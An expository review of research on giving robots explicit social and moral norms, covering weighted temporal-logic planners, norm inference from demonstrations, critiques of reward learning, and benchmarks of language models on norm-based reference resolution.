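The robot plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. Most MDPs also include a reward for the agent, but this one doesn't need it. Instead, each state has labels for what is true in it, such as "the rooms are clean".

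The norms are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about time. It adds four operators to ordinary logic: X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). Kasenberg and Scheutz's example is a robot vacuum cleaner with up to four norms:

| Norm | LTL formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
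| Do not injure people or let them get injured | for every x: G (human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are talking | for every h: G (human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h))) | 5 |

Earlier researchers had worked out how to find the plan most likely to satisfy an LTL formula. Their method turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels step by step and tracks whether the robot is satisfying the formula. But if the norms conflict, every plan has a zero chance of satisfying them all, so the method cannot distinguish better plans from worse ones.

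Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot keep or suspend each norm at every step. When it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays in its current state, as if the step had never happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The violation cost of a course of events is the sum of these payments over time:

Viol = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is 0.99 in all their tests, so each step of delay makes a violation count for 1% less. Kasenberg (2018) gives a more intuitive version in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*. Each norm's violation score is the discounted number of moments that one would have to cut from the sequence of events for the rest of it to obey the norm. The total is the sum of these scores, weighted by each norm's importance.

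To find the best plan, the algorithm combines the MDP and all the automata into one larger MDP. It then uses value iteration, which starts with rough cost estimates for each state and repeatedly corrects them using the costs of the states that can follow. The resulting policy, which specifies what to do in each state, minimises the expected violation cost. The algorithm does this once, before the robot moves. While acting, the robot also revises which norms to count as suspended at earlier steps, based on what has happened since.

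### A puddle, broken glass and a phone call

The tests took place in a simulated home with two rooms. A person has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step and, in three of the four scenarios, a 20% chance of making a new mess. In the simplest scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot always obey because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. If the battery ran out, the robot could never clean again, so it cleans for as long as it can and then suspends the norm while it recharges.

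In the other scenarios, the robot has to weigh norms against each other:

| Scenario | Option | Calculation | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait until it dries | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² | 2.97 |
| Puddle | Vacuum it up | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Broken glass | Leave it for just one step | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 | 5,001 |
| Broken glass | Vacuum it up | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Glass and phone call | Warn the person, leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) | 103.96 |
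| Glass and phone call | Vacuum it up | 200 × 1 | 200 |

The puddle would damage the robot but dries by itself in three steps, so the robot waits and meanwhile cleans up any new messes in the other room. The glass stays where it is and injures the person every time they come in. Since the robot has no way to warn them in this scenario, it vacuums up the glass even though this damages the robot.

In the last scenario, the robot interrupts the person's phone call to warn them, so that they can enter the room safely, and it never clears up the glass. The robot needs one step to reach the person, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone by then, so interrupting adds only 3.96 to the expected penalty. Leaving the floor dirty for good adds another 100 (the sum of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on).

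The decisions about the puddle and the unannounced glass are robust. The robot would vacuum up the puddle only if damage to itself weighed less than 2.97. It would leave the glass for a step only if the chance of the person walking in were below about 0.5%, compared with 12.5% in the model.

The decision about the phone call is sensitive to the chosen parameters. If the robot's own safety had a weight below about 104 instead of 200, the robot would vacuum up the glass without interrupting the caller. Doubling the weight of cleaning from 1 to 2 would have the same effect, because warning the person would then cost 203.96. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 would also have this effect, because a permanently dirty floor would then cost 200 by itself. The influence of γ is awkward, because Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced it only to keep the cost of endless violations finite.

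The robot could also avoid interrupting by standing next to the person until they hang up. The glass is harmless until then, because the person doesn't change rooms while on the phone. Kasenberg and Scheutz don't give a penalty for this option. With their weights, however, interrupting has a penalty of 5, which is worthwhile if it removes even a 0.0125% chance of injury. The risk that the person hangs up and walks off before the robot can speak is probably high enough to justify interrupting.

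Kasenberg reports that the robot's choices matched the researchers' intuitions about the right behaviour. That is a reasonable first check, but the same researchers chose the weights, and in the tests they did not ask anyone else what the robot should have done.

### What the method needs to know

The weights are the most obvious weakness. Scheutz objected in 2014 that robots would not have the numbers to calculate moral utilities, and this method also needs numbers. It needs fewer, since it weights norms rather than every possible outcome, and the robot can identify which norm it suspended. But somebody still has to decide that an injury is 200 times as bad as damage to a vacuum cleaner. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their algorithm requires norms and weights in advance, and suggest combining it with methods that learn norms from instruction or from other agents' behaviour. The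 graded normative demand in Malle's experiments might be another source of weights, though people's rankings of words like "unacceptable" and "forbidden" don't supply ratios.

They also mention strict rankings as an alternative. Their weights behave like a strict ranking when outcomes are certain, but not when an injury is only possible. With γ at 0.99, the total penalty for breaking a norm forever is 100 times its weight. A floor that stays dirty forever (100) is therefore still better than one moment of damage to the robot (200), and damage that lasts forever (20,000) is better than one certain injury now (40,000). But a single 0.4% risk of injuring someone has an expected penalty of only 160, so the robot would accept that risk to avoid a moment of damage to itself. This is hard to reconcile with Scheutz's earlier sympathy for the idea that rights trump utility.

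In the elder-care case, the robot's decision depends on a forecast about the wireless network as well as on the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that giving painkillers without permission carries a penalty of 50 and each step of pain carries a penalty of 1. If the robot knows that the connection will return within 68 steps, the penalty for waiting is less than 50, so it should let the person suffer until then. If the outage will last longer, it should give the painkillers at once. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot knows all such probabilities, but concede that this is rarely true in practice. They suggest drawing on existing work on planning in partly unknown worlds.

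They also call it debatable whether later wrongs should count for less. At γ = 0.99, an injury 69 steps from now counts half as much as one now. Of the alternatives they consider, planning only up to a fixed horizon is equally short-sighted, and minimising the average cost per step over an infinite future gives any temporary violation no weight. They suggest some hybrid but don't develop one.

Computation may be the hardest limit for a household robot. The robot must choose whether to keep or suspend each norm, so four norms create 16 combinations for every physical action, and 20 norms create more than a million. Each norm's automaton also multiplies the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz propose rules of thumb for picking the norms likely to matter. The 2018 algorithm doesn't include the idea that contexts activate small sets of norms, though it would fit well here.

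Finally, LTL has no deontic operators. The method treats every formula as an obligation, so it has no direct way to represent permissions, and the robot cannot reason about its duties. Kasenberg accepts this and names temporal deontic logics as future work. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a TU Wien dissertation, Neufeld (2023) agrees that the method can handle conflicting obligations but argues that it cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once an agent has broken another norm. This may be slightly too harsh, because "If you give painkillers without permission, report it later" can be written in LTL as a separate norm, which the robot could keep while suspending the ban. The robot still could not work out such a duty for itself, or recognise that reporting a breach is worse than avoiding one.

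### Later planners

Jackson and colleagues, at the Colorado School of Mines, worked on the problem of context in DIARC itself. Their robot recognises places from laser scans and tells a task planner where it is. Norms have the form C ⟹ op(x), which is close to the group's oldest notation, and the planner turns each one into a constraint on every step of a plan. If x is forbidden in context C, C and x must never be true together.

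In the researchers' test, a person asks the robot to report who is in a room. The robot has to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. One norm forbids taking pictures in a washroom. The planner produced the three-step plan in a corridor, a laboratory and a study room. In the washroom it found no plan and returned the minimal set of conflicting requirements, which showed that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. The older system checked only immediate actions and their direct effects, so it could have made the noise before discovering that the next step was forbidden. The demonstration was small, and the researchers specified the norms by hand, played back recorded scans and did not have the robot carry out the plans.

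Jackson and colleagues' norms have no weights, so the planner can only refuse when norms conflict. Refusing is fine in the washroom, but for the patient in pain it amounts to choosing one of the two violations. The planner's output would show which requirements conflicted, which could help the robot explain its refusal. Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm can choose between violations but, unlike the planner, has no system for recognising contexts.

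*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) uses explicit deontic operators both to choose actions and to explain those choices. The program supervises an agent that learns by trial and error, so it doesn't need to know in advance how likely each outcome is. For each available action, the program derives the obligations and prohibitions that apply and counts the violations. It then allows the agent only the actions with the fewest violations. If several remain and all break some norm, it gives priority to those that protect the more important value.

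They tested it on a simulated taxi that has to head for safety in a hurricane. Over 100 episodes, the average number of times the taxi failed to do so fell from 6.97 to zero, while the share of passengers it delivered fell from 98% to 55%. If a passenger asks why the taxi drove towards a shelter instead of their hotel, the program can list the norms that each direction would break and trace the decision back to the hurricane. But counting broken norms is a crude way to resolve conflicts. The program uses values only to break ties, so it would break one grave norm rather than two trivial ones.

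## Can norms be learned from observed behaviour, rewards or language models?

Someone has to supply the norms that a robot's planner weighs against each other, and asking people about each one is slow. A robot might instead learn them by watching, as children do from age two or three. Malle and colleagues identify four kinds of evidence available to such a learner: instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

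Instructions are the most direct evidence of a norm. A sign or a sentence states the norm, and words such as "suggested" or "required" show how strongly people demand it. Signs are scarce and people seldom spell norms out, but behaviour is everywhere. A newcomer to a cafeteria, for example, can see whether people clear their own tables. However, not all common behaviour follows a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. Malle and colleagues suggest two ways to tell the difference. First, people queue in much the same way, but they eat ice cream in many different ways. Second, people in a queue wait even though they would all rather order at once, and their waiting benefits the others in the line. To use this second clue, a robot has to work out what people want and what they gave up, which no algorithm could do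 in 2019.

Prohibitions are harder to learn from observation, because obeying one looks the same as having no wish to break it. A robot can learn from inaction only if it knows what people would do without the prohibition. Suppose 5% of library visitors would take a phone call if there were no ban. Without a ban, the chance of seeing no calls among 100 visitors would be only 0.6%, so a robot that saw none could reasonably guess that calls were banned. For rarer acts, such as hitting the librarian, no realistic amount of watching would help.

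Disapproval is much clearer evidence of a norm, since anyone who hears people scold a queue-jumper learns that queuing is expected. But somebody has to break the norm first, and this happens least in well-behaved communities, where one would want to train a robot. Approval doesn't solve this problem, because people aren't praised for queuing.

### Inferring a rule from what an agent does

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, supply the missing baseline by comparing the observed agent with one that acts at random. They look for a formula in linear temporal logic that the observed agent violates much less:

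score = violation cost of the observed behaviour − violation cost of random behaviour

The violation cost is the same discounted count of suspended moments that their planner uses. A lower score means the formula explains the behaviour better. A formula that is always true scores zero, because the random agent obeys it too. The search keeps a population of 100 formulas, recombines and mutates them for 50 generations, and returns those that no other formula beats on both fit and brevity.

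They tried this in two small simulated worlds. In SlimChance, an agent can try to reach a good state, but trying works only 1% of the time. The demonstrator's norm was "always be in the good state", so it tried at every step. It succeeded once in three runs of ten steps. When the score counted only the states the agent reached, 18 of 20 searches returned the absurd formula "always false", which fitted exactly as well as the true norm. When the score used the agent's actions instead, all 20 searches found the true norm. In the long run, an agent that always tries is in the good state about twice as often as one that acts at random, but ten steps are far too few to show this.

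In CleaningWorld, a vacuum cleaner with a small battery followed the norm "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". All 20 searches returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", and none returned the actual norm. But the first formula is simpler than the actual norm and produces the same behaviour, and the algorithm found it even though the robot never finished cleaning in the ten steps observed. The two norms would allow different behaviour if the robot also had a mop, and the demonstrations couldn't show whether vacuuming itself was required. The search took about nine hours for this world of 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a method that learns rewards would probably have handled both worlds faster.

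The method finds what an agent reliably brings about, but its score doesn't account for whether a community follows the rule and demands it of others. A high-scoring rule therefore need not be a norm. For example, people at the beach eat more ice cream than a random agent would, so "always eventually eat ice cream" could score well.

In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz take the norms as given and infer how important each one is. As Kasenberg explains, their algorithm compares the observed policy with the policy that would minimise the violation cost under a given set of weights. It then adjusts the weights to minimise the relative entropy between the two, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

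This could replace the hand-set weights in their planner, but many different weights often fit the same behaviour. An observer who saw the robot vacuum wait for the puddle to dry, for example, could not tell whether damage had a weight of 3 or its actual weight of 200. The observer would need to see many different conflicts, and serious ones are rare.

### The case against learning rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches others and infers a reward function, a way of scoring outcomes that makes sense of the observed behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues had proposed it as a route to "value alignment", or making AI systems do what people want. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, replied that it could not by itself produce an agent that answers for its actions. People may ask a robot in a queue what it is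 doing, why, and which norm it is following, but from a reward function the robot can work out only that standing there scores higher than pushing in.

Malle and colleagues add that an agent which doesn't represent norms can't recognise that two of them conflict, or explain how it settled the conflict. It also can't tell whether the best action reflects a norm, a desire or convenience (people walk upright, but no norm requires it). In a classroom, it might conclude that a teacher who behaves differently from the students is breaking the rules.

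Arnold and colleagues give the example of a shop trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the customer. Getting caught stealing it costs 100. Stealing therefore has a higher expected value than buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%, and a robot that watches such customers will learn to steal. They admit that this is a problem for any learner that relies on observation, which would include their own norm inference.

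Their technical objection is that standard reward functions don't take account of earlier states. Suppose norms require an agent to keep walking back and forth between the two ends of a corridor. In the middle, the right direction depends on which end the agent has just left. A standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so the best policy for it can be one that always chooses the same direction in the middle, which will be wrong half the time.

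In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) tested this with a robot that should care for a patient only if the patient's last signal was consent. At each step, the patient had a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The state recorded any current signal and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. In 500 trials, each with 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, the reward learner then did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps.

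They conclude that no reward function over these states could capture the norm, because the states don't include the patient's last signal. This seems wrong, because a robot can follow the norm perfectly using only the information in the state, by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating its previous action. A reward for doing exactly that would teach it the norm. The learner probably failed because it attached rewards to states rather than to actions in states. Since the signals arrive at random, rewards that depend only on the state make the same action best everywhere. The robot can then learn only to give care always or never, and either policy is wrong about half the time.

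The corridor example has no such loophole, but an obvious fix is to add the missing memory to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that designers who knew which parts of the past to store would already know the norm, and that a robot that stored everything would never be in the same state twice. A system could also add memory as it learns. They point out that norm inference does this, since each formula's automaton tracks only the history the formula needs, and they accept that recurrent neural networks might too. So the objection applies to reward learning in its standard, memoryless form.

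The best defence of reward learning is that the group's own methods are a version of it. A penalty for suspending a norm is a negative reward, and the weight-learning algorithm infers the size of these penalties from behaviour. The main difference is that each penalty belongs to a formula people can read, so the argument about explanations and conflicts still holds. But readability doesn't help to separate norms from desires, because a formula about eating ice cream is just as readable as one about queuing.

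### Turning demonstrations into obligations

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) combines explicit norms with learning by trial and error. The first time the agent sees a demonstrator act in a state, it records that action as obligatory there. If another demonstration shows a different action in the same state, both actions become permitted. The agent treats everything it has never seen as forbidden. It then practises the task, experimenting only where more than one action is permitted.

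The setting is a simulated supermarket with 27 foods and 12 norms, including bans on shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit. In the first test, the agent had to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the shop. It derived a single obligatory action for each of 278 of the 349 accessible non-goal squares (80%) from 1,000 demonstrations. It then completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. Inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours on the same task but recovered a reward similar to the true one.

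This comparison favours the new method. Scheutz and Little generated the demonstrations with an ordinary reinforcement learner that had already trained for 2,500 episodes and lost 50 points for every violation. Their agent therefore started with the results of training that the agent it was compared with still had to do. It would be fairer to compare their agent with one that simply copies the demonstrator, but they leave that for later.

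A more important advantage is that the agent commits no violations while it learns, whereas an ordinary learner on a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 in a single early episode. But this guarantee assumes that actions always succeed and that every demonstrator is faultless. A single shoplifter among the demonstrators would make the agent treat theft as permitted. The guarantee also looks doubtful for norms about duration, because the lab's own method seems to have the memory problem too. If one demonstrator walks from A to B near the exit and another walks from B to A, each step is permitted, so the agent could keep walking back and forth and block the exit.

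A second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It compared two complete shopping trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce, found the locations they shared and recorded what changed there. From this it inferred four obligations: to have a basket, to have something in it, to pay and to be at the exit. Paying is a norm, but putting something in the basket is just the purpose of shopping. The algorithm represents both in the same way, so it has the ice-cream problem too. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that some of the agent's low-level "obligations" may only be the best actions available.

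### Which mug?

Part of the 2017 objection does not apply to language models, because they can state norms and discuss conflicts. Scheutz's group has tested whether the models also apply unstated norms, using reference resolution, the task of working out which object a phrase refers to. For example, "Hand me the mug" means a clean mug if the speaker is serving coffee and a dirty one if they are washing up.

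Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution* (2024), first checked that people use norms to work out which object is meant. They showed 54 participants pictures of mugs and asked which one a person would take. For a waiter, 96.2% chose the empty mug over the full one. For someone cleaning up, 81.4% chose a dirty mug, and for someone cooking in the same kitchen, 88.8% chose a clean one. Abrams and colleagues then gave a robot hand-written rules about actions, objects, settings and contexts. When a request fits several objects, the robot discards those that would lead it to violate a norm. The method worked on a real robot. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, handled such requests inconsistently.

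In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test called SNIC. They wrote 120 scenes covering seven norms and two norm conflicts, such as whether to deal with a hazard before a dirty dish. Then 210 people each read six scenes and chose the object or objects the speaker meant. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most, and used templates to turn them into 9,000 questions.

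They tested 12 models in three ways: with a description of the scene, with an added translation into formal logic, and with the norms listed as well.

| Model | Description | With logic | With logic and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

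Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models have poor knowledge of implicit norms but can mostly follow them once they are stated. The human data make the first conclusion less certain. Across the 51 scenes, people chose only the expected object in 50% of their 460 answers, chose it along with other objects in 34%, and didn't choose it at all in 16%. The researchers had already dropped the 69 scenes where the expected object didn't come first. The 11 models tested scored between 39% and 69% on the same 51 scenes.

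These figures aren't directly comparable, since people could choose several objects. But they suggest that a model can miss the expected answer because the request is ambiguous, rather than because it hasn't learned the norm. In 4,000 of the 9,000 questions, the request is just "pick it up". The list of norms may therefore have helped partly by indicating which reading the researchers intended.

The scores also don't show how well current systems would do. GPT-4.1, from 2025, was the newest model in the test, and ten of the other 11 were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, which the researchers ran in compressed form. GPT-4.1 and the 2024 robot both did well once somebody had written down the right norms. The language model could take them in plain English, whereas the robot needed a programmer to encode them. However, the robot's rules determine its choice, so it can cite them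 as its reason. A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, and SNIC scored only the answers.

### Built-in norms, values and the spirit of a norm

Malle and colleagues concluded in 2019 that observation alone would not produce a norm-competent robot. They proposed a hybrid approach in which designers build in a starting set of legal, moral and social norms for the robot's role. The robot then updates the set using all four kinds of evidence and asks for advice when it needs to. Malle and colleagues accept that some teachers will try to corrupt the robot, and trust the rest of the community to counteract them.

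That trust is the weak point, because a whole community can have bad norms. Olson, who studies norm learning at Northwestern University, argues that a system that learns only from people will give ethical outputs only if it is lucky in its inputs, and that it should have moral guard rails that don't depend on what people happen to teach it. The hybrid design can include these. But if its designers choose the starting norms by studying what a community demands, they will build the community's mistakes into the guard rails.

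The same problem affects Scheutz's 2024 call for "norm alignment" instead of "value alignment". Arnold and Scheutz argue that aligning a system with people's values is not enough if people need to know why it did something and what it would have done in other circumstances. This is a good reason to want explicit norms, but a weaker reason to give up on values. People use values to criticise bad norms and to decide what to do where no norm exists yet, and a robot could need them for the same purposes even if it used norms to explain its everyday behaviour.

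In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz argue that no approach to machine ethics so far, logical or data-based, has considered how to capture the spirit of a norm, which often eludes rigid interpretation. A robot that follows the explicit norm "be quiet" so literally that it won't shout a fire warning in a library misses the norm's purpose. Designers could add an exception for fires, but they would have to think of every other exception too. Language models may have an advantage here, because their training data includes a great deal of human argument about when rules don't apply.

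However, a robot that is allowed to depart from a norm's literal wording is harder to predict and to hold to account, and accountability was Arnold and colleagues' main argument for explicit norms in 2017. One compromise would be to let the robot depart from the wording only when it can name the purpose it is serving and a mistake would be easy to undo. This would allow it to shout about a fire, but might not allow it to give a patient medication without permission.
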